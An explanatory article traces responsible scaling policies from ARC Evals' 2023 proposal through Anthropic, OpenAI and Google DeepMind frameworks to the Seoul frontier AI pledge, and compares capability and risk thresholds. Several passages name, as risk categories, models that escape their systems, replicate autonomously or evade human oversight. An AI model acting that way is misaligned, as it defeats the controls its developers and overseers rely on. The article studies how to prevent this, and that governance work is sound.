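# From responsible scaling policies to the Seoul pledge on intolerable AI risks

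## What it means to commit to a threshold in advance

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI company sets out which model abilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and at what point it would have to stop until it had better ones. The idea comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post published on 26 September 2023 by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made a similar pledge, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each promised to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced it. The pledge covers frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

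A developer that commits to a threshold in advance promises that if a model can do X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that if Y is not ready, it will hold the model back, or stop work on stronger ones, until Y is ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author had worked with METR on the original idea, gives an example. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. X can be quite exact. The would-be attacker in the Carnegie example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and the model reaches the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success (more than 10 percent, for instance).

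A company that waits for the test result before choosing a threshold has to make that choice after it has built the model and spent the money. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (the UK practice paper) lists safety practices that the government offered to leading AI companies on 27 October 2023 without requiring any of them. The government suggested defining thresholds so concretely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. A company that has done so can respond at once, and outsiders can hold it to its commitment.

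The developer uses model evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, to find out whether the model can do X. For weapons, the ideal test would give determined novices the model and basic equipment, and see whether they succeeded in making a weapon more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, most obviously because it would produce weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, evaluators mostly use easier tasks instead, such as biology and chemistry questions, and reason that a model that does badly on those is unlikely to replace an expert adviser.

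Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what a model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, and can also train away its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Deployment means putting the model to use, and it comes in degrees. The UK government distinguished small-scale use inside the company from public release through an interface that the company controls, and both of these from open-sourcing, where the company hands out the weights and cannot get them back. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, whether it protects the weights or blocks harmful requests. (ARC Evals wrote of "protective measures"; the official texts prefer "mitigations".)

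### What ARC Evals proposed

ARC Evals defines an RSP as a policy that specifies how capable a system the developer is ready to handle safely with its current safeguards. The policy also names the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying systems or making them more capable until those safeguards improve. ARC Evals used "scaling" to include training a bigger model, giving an existing one new tools, and finding better ways to prompt it.

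Under this definition, the limit on a model's abilities depends on how well its developer can contain it at a given time, so a company with better security could reasonably set its limit higher. ARC Evals wanted safeguards to stay ahead of dangerous abilities, so the limit can rise as the safeguards improve.

ARC Evals listed five components of a good RSP, each of which answers a question.

| Component | The question it answers |
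|---|---|
| Limits | Which observations about dangerous abilities would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be? |
| Protections | Which aspects of the present safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks? |
| Evaluation | By what procedures will the developer promptly catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit? |
| Response | If a model goes past a limit and safeguards cannot improve quickly, is the developer prepared to pause, and to handle the dangerous model with enough caution? |
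| Accountability | How does the developer make sure that it keeps its commitments, let outsiders verify and criticise them, and avoid changing them hastily or out of sight? |

A policy could contain the first four and still be worth little without accountability, because the developer would set the limit, run the test, read the result and decide whether the result counts, all in private. The phrase "or strongly might be" in the entry on limits also matters because it means that a developer should act on serious doubt and not wait for proof.

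### The bioweapons example

ARC Evals illustrated the scheme with biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and perhaps cause a pandemic, but few people have that expertise. A language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail would make that expertise widely available, and some biologists had already argued that such models might remove some of the existing barriers to building such weapons.

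A developer whose model had this ability would need two safeguards:

- Information security strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights. The developer needs this before it is safe to build the model at all.
- Control over use, so that nobody can get the model to help with a bioweapon. Restrictions on access, monitoring, and training the model to refuse are all possible means, provided that they work with very high reliability. The developer needs this before it deploys the model.

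Security comes first because a model's weights can be stolen as soon as training has produced them, whether or not the product has launched. Whoever takes them can remove the model's refusals and run it where nobody is monitoring it, so even perfect control over customers would not help.

A developer that cannot control how its model is used must not deploy it, and ARC Evals counted internal use as deployment, so the company's own staff could not use it either. A developer that cannot secure the weights must protect them as well as it can and build no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. A developer with both safeguards in place may continue. ARC Evals wanted to allow this because an ability to help with bioweapons would probably arrive together with very beneficial abilities, for example in medical research.

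If security has to be in place before a model exists, the developer must predict what the model will be able to do before anyone can test it. ARC Evals implicitly acknowledged this difficulty when it told developers what to do with insecure weights they already had. The UK government later suggested a partial answer: test earlier or similar models before training begins and see how dangerous abilities grow with size. The Carnegie Endowment piece describes another, a buffer that requires safeguards once tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, without waiting until it has clearly arrived. It is also stricter about failure, since a developer that cannot meet the conditions should not even store the model.

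ARC Evals's second example was of models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. Developers of such models would need information security that held against outsiders and potentially against the model itself. ARC Evals thought that sufficient safeguards for some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require major scientific advances, and that an RSP might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

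In 2024 the Carnegie author still judged that even the best models did not seem close to the line for bioweapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models could do this, but the companies acted on the doubt, which is roughly what "strongly might be" requires.

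### The case for it

ARC Evals argued that an RSP should appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some want a moratorium because they think AI could be extremely dangerous. Others think it is too early to worry and want to build more advanced systems to learn what the threats are. A conditional commitment gives each camp what it would want if its forecast came true. Development halts if dangerous abilities appear and otherwise continues, so a sceptic who turns out to be right has lost little beyond the cost of running the tests.

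All of this depends on the tests being accurate, as ARC Evals said. It also conceded that the science of evaluating models for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Somebody who thinks the danger is close and the tests are crude has little reason to accept the framework. The Carnegie author grants that it is unlikely to be conservative enough for people who believe the risks are huge and imminent.

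The second argument was more practical. General promises of caution don't help a company decide whether to spend its next million on security, on refusals or on research into controlling models. Once it has written down which abilities it could not handle today, it knows which tests are crucial and which safeguards it will need first. There is some evidence that this happens, though it is self-reported. Anthropic, whose policy arranges safeguards in levels, said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of reaching the third level by the time its models required it.

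ARC Evals also saw RSPs as practice for rules that would bind everyone. Companies can adopt a voluntary policy quickly, learn which tests and safeguards work, and revise it while outside critics compare the companies' policies. Regulators could then use methods that worked and hire people who had used them. ARC Evals did not want the law to copy the companies' policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves.

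### A voluntary promise, and whose it was

These commitments are voluntary in the sense that no law requires a company to make them, and the company can rewrite them. For example, *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety policies, records that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances.

ARC Evals wrote, "We expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI," and presented RSPs as a first step that worried companies could take on their own before regulation followed. It clarified that passage a month later, after readers objected, and also allowed for a clause under which a developer might keep scaling if less cautious rivals would not stop. The Carnegie Endowment piece argues on commercial grounds that nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards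 large profits in the long run. It adds that as a given ability gets cheaper to produce, more developers will have it, including some that promised nothing.

The essay *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* goes further, arguing that RSPs lack core components of ordinary risk management, let companies oversell what they deliver, and would therefore do harm by default. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Those commitments were not RSPs, so the study is only indirect evidence of how companies treat their own thresholds. The result on weight security is still concerning, because that safeguard has to come first in the bioweapons example.

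The companies' voluntary pledge of May 2024, usually called the Seoul Commitments, has eight paragraphs on how a developer will assess severe risks, keep them within thresholds and account for its actions. The Ministerial Statement (the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024) is a separate declaration on AI policy that ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made on 22 May.

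The companies' pledge was separate from the ministers' plan to develop proposals on thresholds, though the two are easily confused because the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the pledge at a summit they hosted. Only the companies promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government reported that the companies had signed an agreement the day before and that the countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals". The ministers never used the word "intolerable". They wrote of thresholds at which risks would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations, and they planned to identify these with companies, civil society and academics and to consider proposals before the next summit, in France.

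## How the proposal reached companies, the UK government and the Seoul summit

ARC Evals named and structured an idea that several groups had been working towards since spring 2023. By the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, three leading developers had written policies of this kind, and the UK government had taken up the idea under a slightly different name.

### Before the proposal

Much of the reasoning behind RSPs was already in print by May 2023. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) asked developers to test whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them that way. Extreme harm meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of nine dangerous abilities included cyberattack, deception, help with weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which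 a model escapes the system it runs on, earns money and rents computers to run other AI systems.

They wrote that a developer should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if results are sufficiently concerning. The developer could then study what had gone wrong, change its training methods, or train a smaller model. To make pausing easier, they suggested that developers keep other projects ready to use the idle computers and avoid promising customers or investors a specific model by a set date.

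They also advised companies to write internal policies on how to respond to test results, but did not specify which results should trigger a response. A developer that followed their advice would still have to decide what counted as "sufficiently concerning", and could put off the decision until it had seen the results. They did propose thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these were for deciding when competing developers should warn one another. A high threshold would let a company raise the alarm without revealing much about its model.

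Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. METR, which was then part of the center and called ARC Evals, credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content of RSPs.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was meanwhile surveying experts on what developers should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people between 26 April and 8 May 2023 to rate 50 statements about companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks). Fifty-one responded, including 25 who worked at such companies. Forty-seven agreed, 38 of them strongly, that these companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous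 capabilities are detected", and two disagreed.

That is weaker support for a pause than it appears, because the statement did not say which abilities were dangerous enough. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement throughout the survey, and they listed what a company should do on finding a dangerous ability as an open question. Company staff also supported pausing less strongly than other respondents, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, although the difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Of all 50 practices, notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model had the least support, at 42 percent, although 92 percent wanted companies to share information about security incidents with each other.

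When the survey invited further suggestions, one respondent proposed that companies set out "red lines" for their work in advance. Participants at a workshop held during the survey said more research was needed on how to define thresholds and adjust them over time. Schuett and colleagues also mentioned that the Alignment Research Center was already developing a standard for leading AI companies on testing for dangerous abilities, so the work behind the September proposal had probably begun by then.

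Some of the same people were involved in both papers. Seven of the 33 survey respondents who agreed to be named also co-wrote the paper on extreme risks, as did two members of the survey team. The papers show that people inside and around the leading companies were converging on a conditional pause, but are poor evidence of what anyone else thought.

Later in 2023, the Centre returned to the question of pausing with a scheme for companies to coordinate. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its competitors would also pause related work, whereas an RSP binds only the company that writes it.

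### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), apply to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released at the time. The companies promised "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do, for all major public releases. They would pay particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased weights, limiting access to staff who needed it, and to publish reports on each significant new model, including its safety tests.

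The detailed commitments set no threshold at which a test result would oblige a company to hold a model back, although the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release. A company could discover that its model helped people build weapons, report as much as it could responsibly disclose, and release the model anyway without breaking its promises on testing and reporting.

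The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The commitments soon became a baseline for the companies' own policies. Anthropic noted that the safeguards it required for its existing models overlapped substantially with its July commitments, and OpenAI presented its later framework as one way of meeting them.

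### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the general proposal. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program would be at ASL-1, which requires no special safeguards. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and believed the other leading models of the day belonged there too. Models at this level might give some information about building a bioweapon, but either a search engine could find the same information or the model gave it too unreliably to be useful.

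A model reached ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. It also reached ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at 50 percent of a listed set of tasks. A model that did not meet either condition at first still counted if it could do so after further work costing less than 1 percent of what its training had cost.

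Anthropic attached two sets of safeguards to each level. It had to meet the containment measures to hold a model's weights, and the deployment measures to use the model, inside or outside the company. At ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic promised to have this security in place before it trained such a model. Before deployment, it would add automated misuse detection and controls on internal use, and have experts stage attacks to test every form of access it planned to offer.

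Anthropic also committed not to deploy an ASL-3 model if testing by world-class red-teamers showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's announcement of the policy contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which is a fair description of what it and the other companies had promised the White House two months earlier. More generally, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a given level.

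Anthropic did not define ASL-4. It promised to write the tests for that level before training an ASL-3 model, and to follow the same pattern for each higher level. It reasoned that biosafety levels describe pathogens that already exist, whereas nobody had yet built an AI system at the higher levels, so detailed rules for one would almost certainly become outdated. This was a sensible way to avoid writing bad rules, but it meant that for the most dangerous models the company had committed in advance only to a deadline for choosing a threshold.

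Anthropic would measure a model's danger against a baseline that could change, so a model might move down a level if, for example, society's defences improved or dangerous information became widely available by other means. According to a footnote, other companies' language models could not shift the baseline in this way, so a competitor releasing something catastrophic would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same.

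The policy placed little burden on Anthropic at first. The company assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint perhaps within a year or two. Its board approved the policy and had to approve any changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helped govern the company.

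### The UK government's request

Michelle Donelan, the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which the government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Six companies did so on 27 October. The government published its practice paper the same day, so readers could compare what the companies did with what the government thought they might adopt.

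The first of the nine practices in the paper is "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for a policy of setting thresholds, testing models against them and deciding in advance how to respond. Several others, including those on red-teaming, securing weights, reporting vulnerabilities and labelling AI-generated material, closely follow the White House commitments. The UK had added thresholds to a list that the largest American companies had largely accepted.

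The government described the practices as a menu for companies to consider and said they were not government policy. In Parliament, Donelan compared the idea to a smoke alarm. The comparison fits the scheme's detection of danger better than its response, because a smoke alarm warns people but doesn't require them to act.

Anthropic could answer the first item with a policy already in force. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for such policies and would like every frontier developer to adopt one. It called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

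Meanwhile, ARC Evals was becoming more careful about how governments might use its proposal. The September version of its *Responsible Scaling Policies* called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes, and expressed hope that they would not be "unduly burdensome". On 26 October, the day before the UK publications, ARC Evals replaced this passage with its warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and added that RSPs had not been "designed for policymakers". METR attributes the change to readers who worried that ARC Evals would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. Its own staff disagreed on both questions.

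### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. It grades each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Grade | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do if this grade remains after safeguards |
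|---|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | Deploy the model and develop it further |
| Medium | Make existing experts meaningfully better able to create a known threat | Deploy the model and develop it further |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Develop the model further, but not deploy it |
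| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone to create a known one, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | Neither deploy the model nor develop it further |

OpenAI planned to grade every model twice, running the same tests with and without safeguards. The grade without safeguards would determine how much security the model needed, which makes sense because a thief could remove the safeguards. The grade with safeguards would determine whether OpenAI could deploy the model and whether the company could keep improving it.

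Anthropic specified in advance the safeguards that an ASL-3 model would need, whereas OpenAI mostly left the choice of safeguards open and required that they bring the grade down to medium before deployment. Outsiders can check a list of safeguards more easily, but a company could complete the list and still have an unsafe model, which is presumably why Anthropic added the condition about red-teaming results. OpenAI's rule limits the risk directly, but it works only if the tests can show whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

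OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them, but some were fairly specific. For example, a model reached medium on cyberattacks if it more than doubled how fast operators could do key tasks. It reached critical on autonomy if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human instruction, escape under existing security, or conduct AI research entirely by itself. The company set up a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from different parts of the organisation, to prepare such decisions for its leadership and board.

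Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies' pledge in Seoul. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. These levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company aimed to repeat its early-warning tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. The framework described a range of security measures and deployment limits, from light to strict, but the company would draw up a response plan only when a model triggered a warning, so the framework set out the conditions of an if-then commitment more fully than the responses.

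### The summit in Seoul

The UK and South Korean governments announced the companies' pledge on 21 May 2024. The sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. By then, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published the kind of policy that ARC Evals described. The other thirteen were promising to write one, and several of them had taken no part in the White House commitments or the UK exercise. By 7 February 2025, the two governments had added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA to the list.

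The pledge to set thresholds for intolerable risks reached well beyond the American companies that had dominated the earlier rounds. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Mistral in France. Zhipu.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax are Chinese. The Chinese government did not join the Ministerial Statement, in which countries promised to work together on thresholds, although it had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park six months earlier. China is also missing from the leaders' declaration, which leaders representing ten countries and the European Union agreed to on the summit's first day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

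The leaders also kept some distance from the pledge. In their declaration they "note" the companies' commitments, which is diplomatic language for acknowledging something without endorsing it or taking responsibility for it. The Australian government counts the declaration, its annex and the Ministerial Statement as the summit's three outcome documents, leaving out the companies' pledge.

There was already some reason to doubt how well voluntary promises would work. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024 Politico had reported that three of them had yet to give the promised access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test models. Computer Weekly asked Donelan's department whether voluntary commitments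 were enough, given these problems, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the new pledge "a historic first".

### Who influenced whom

METR claims to have introduced the concept of an RSP, and the best support for this comes from Anthropic. When it announced its own policy, Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with "leadership in originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired it. Anthropic also thanked the group for help with its evaluation procedures, particularly the tests for autonomy. A company has little to gain from crediting another organisation in this way, so the acknowledgement is stronger evidence than METR's own account.

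It is harder to judge how much of OpenAI's framework came from ARC Evals. In the framework, OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing RSPs, linked to ARC Evals' page and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches, so it clearly knew of the proposal and saw its own framework as related. But OpenAI staff had also helped to write the paper on extreme risks in May, and some of the design may have come from that work.

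The UK practice paper acknowledges work done outside government, so ARC Evals likely had some influence on it. But the exchange ran both ways. ARC Evals opened its post by saying it had been "consulting with several parties" on RSPs, and a footnote there cites a speech and tweets by Donelan, a press release from a California state senator and a blog post by Anthropic. This footnote is in the text as revised on 26 October, and the September version has a footnote at the same point. Donelan was therefore discussing responsible scaling in public before her government published its paper, and quite possibly before ARC Evals published its post. Anthropic described its policy as following the spirit of both ARC Evals' framework and "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US.

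ARC Evals may have suggested the idea to officials in private before anyone wrote about it. If so, the footnote would be evidence of its influence after all. The order of publication doesn't reliably show who had an idea first, since Anthropic published before ARC Evals despite having worked from ARC Evals' ideas.

The wording of the Ministerial Statement also suggests that ARC Evals' vocabulary had reached the officials who prepared it, directly or through somebody else who had adopted it. In its post, ARC Evals used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the second dangerous ability it described, that of models to spread by copying themselves. The statement uses the same phrase for one of the ways in which a model might evade human oversight. The ministers could instead have used "self-proliferation", as Shevlane and colleagues had, or "self-replicate", as in the White House text.

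That phrase is in the ministers' text, however, and the companies' pledge is the one that most resembles an RSP. The published pledge does not credit a drafter. It has counterparts to all five of ARC Evals' components, from limits to accountability, but anyone drafting it in May 2024 could have found most of these in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework or the UK practice paper. Its two central terms are "thresholds" and "mitigations", which the UK government and OpenAI had already used, whereas ARC Evals had written of "limits" and "protective measures". Both of the later terms are also common in ordinary risk management, so this is only slight evidence that the UK paper and the companies' own policies were more direct models for the Seoul text than ARC Evals' proposal was.

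## Setting the threshold: which risks are intolerable, and who decides

ARC Evals (now METR), the UK government and the companies at Seoul each described a different kind of threshold. ARC Evals asked developers to check what a model can do against a list of "specific observations about dangerous capabilities".

In the UK government's scheme, a company first decides which outcome to avoid, such as releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It then works out which abilities would lead to that outcome and describes what a tester would observe if a model had them, precisely enough for observers to agree. The government doubted that any fixed set of tests could reliably catch every risk, so it wanted companies to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well. It also expected a gap between what a threshold was meant to prevent and what its tests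 could measure, and asked companies to keep narrowing that gap.

Under paragraph II of the Seoul pledge, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then assesses whether a model has breached them and monitors how close the model is to doing so. The pledge doesn't specify who decides that a risk is intolerable. Presumably the company does, since it writes the thresholds, but it could adopt a limit chosen by a regulator or a panel of experts.

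The UK government's standard was that observers should agree on whether a threshold has been breached. In the pledge, this became a sentence in the definitions at the end: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company could meet the pledge's version with a test that only its own staff can run or interpret.

Paragraph II also contains requirements missing from the two earlier descriptions of thresholds. A company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. The examples matter because outsiders learn little from a phrase like "significant help with biological weapons" until the company describes a case that would count. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which the country where the company is headquartered is a party.

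Under the Seoul pledge, companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". The UK government had already suggested consulting outsiders, on the grounds that thresholds often concern harms and benefits to the rest of society. The Seoul companies promised to do this, but the wording apparently lets each company decide whom to trust and when to involve its government. The pledge also has no procedure for resolving conflicting advice from the signatories' home governments.

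Paragraph II doesn't specify any kind of risk or set a level. Companies can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context in which people will use the model, or other relevant factors. One company could promise to act as soon as a model can help a novice make a weapon. Another could promise to keep its own estimate of expected deaths below a number it chose. Both would comply, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was stricter.

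It is also unclear whether companies should compare a model with the thresholds before or after adding safeguards. Paragraph II concerns risks that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, which suggests assessing the model without safeguards. But under paragraph IV, companies proceed only if the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. Assessing the model after safeguards works for a limit on expected harm, which safeguards reduce, but less well for a limit on what a model can do. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not remove the knowledge from the model. The model stays over the limit however good the filter is, so the company needs another way to decide whether the filter is good enough.

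Since the pledge names no risks, companies and researchers can draw up very different lists. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, added risks including discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only abilities that malicious users could exploit. They widened it after concluding from workshops and new policy proposals that the most probable harms would build up gradually, as organisations adopted AI in critical areas. Their definition of an intolerable risk includes severe harm from "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

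A list that broad is hard to turn into thresholds that observers would agree on, because people disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome, and one model's release rarely causes such changes. Raman and colleagues accept that different risks need different responses. They would consider halting development if a model could help with weapons, but for misinformation they suggest restricting some uses or requiring safeguards.

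### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how much harm the developer will accept, given its likelihood and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the two. As an example of a risk threshold, it suggests that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

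They found that AI companies did not appear to have any thresholds of this kind. OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds", but its thresholds described what a model could do and gave no likelihood of harm.

An invented example shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose the chance of a biological attack that kills one million people is 0.10 percent a year, and releasing a model without safeguards would raise it to 0.15 percent. The increase is 0.05 percentage points, so the model adds 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500 expected deaths a year. The developer has promised not to release anything that adds more than 100 expected deaths a year.

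One assessor thinks the planned safeguards would stop 90 percent of the additional attacks. That leaves 50 expected deaths, so she approves the release. Her colleague thinks they would stop 70 percent, which leaves 150, so he rejects it. The model stays within the limit only if the safeguards stop at least 80 percent, and the assessors have no record of past attacks they could use to work out whether the true figure is above or below that. The 0.05-point figure is also a guess, because it depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and how many of them would succeed with the model's help.

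The assessors agree about the model itself. If the developer had instead asked whether the model could guide a novice through making a particular pathogen, both would have given the same answer. The developer would then have known that it needed safeguards, but not whether the planned ones were good enough. A capability threshold makes it easier to agree on when to act, but doesn't settle how much protection is sufficient.

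The example counts only the risk that the model adds. The total after release would be 1,500 expected deaths a year, but 1,000 of those were already expected without the model, so a limit of 100 on the total would have been exceeded before the model existed. For dangers that AI makes worse, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase, measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

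To measure an increase, the developer has to choose a baseline, which could be a world without AI or one that already contains its competitors' models. If each company includes in its baseline what competitors have released or are about to release, each can justify behaving recklessly because the others will. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and reject it, especially for open-weight models, which a company cannot withdraw after release.

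The developer also has to decide which attacks to count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. They also warn that a limit covering fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI company that set a generous limit for each of ten types of attack could meet all ten and still accept a large overall risk.

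Despite these difficulties, risk thresholds have advantages. A company can measure the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget accordingly. If it sets a capability threshold for each without estimating the risk, it may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one area than in the other. The harm a model does also depends not only on its capabilities but on who has access to it, how many of those people want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared.

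Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the main ways a model's abilities could lead to harm. It would start with a few important scenarios, because it can't map everything people might do with a general-purpose model. From this map it would estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to proceed. The uncertain risk estimates still affect where the threshold is set, but the company doesn't have to settle them again just before a launch.

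### Thresholds for biological weapons at five companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all set limits on help with biological weapons, based mainly on what the model can do. Anthropic has changed its policy most often. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Google DeepMind wording summarised below is from September 2025, and the Meta and Microsoft wording is from their first frameworks, published in February 2025.

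| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | Weapon | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Significant help in making or obtaining the weapon and deploying it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (May 2026) | Anyone developing such a weapon | New chemical or biological weapons | The model could take the place of world-leading specialists from start to finish |
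| OpenAI, High | Novices with some relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift | People with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Critical | Depends on the scenario; one concerns people with low or moderate skill | Chemical and biological weapons, known or new | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a whole attack scenario, and Meta could not reduce the risk |
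| Microsoft, High or Critical | Anyone seeking such a weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Significant help, graded by severity |

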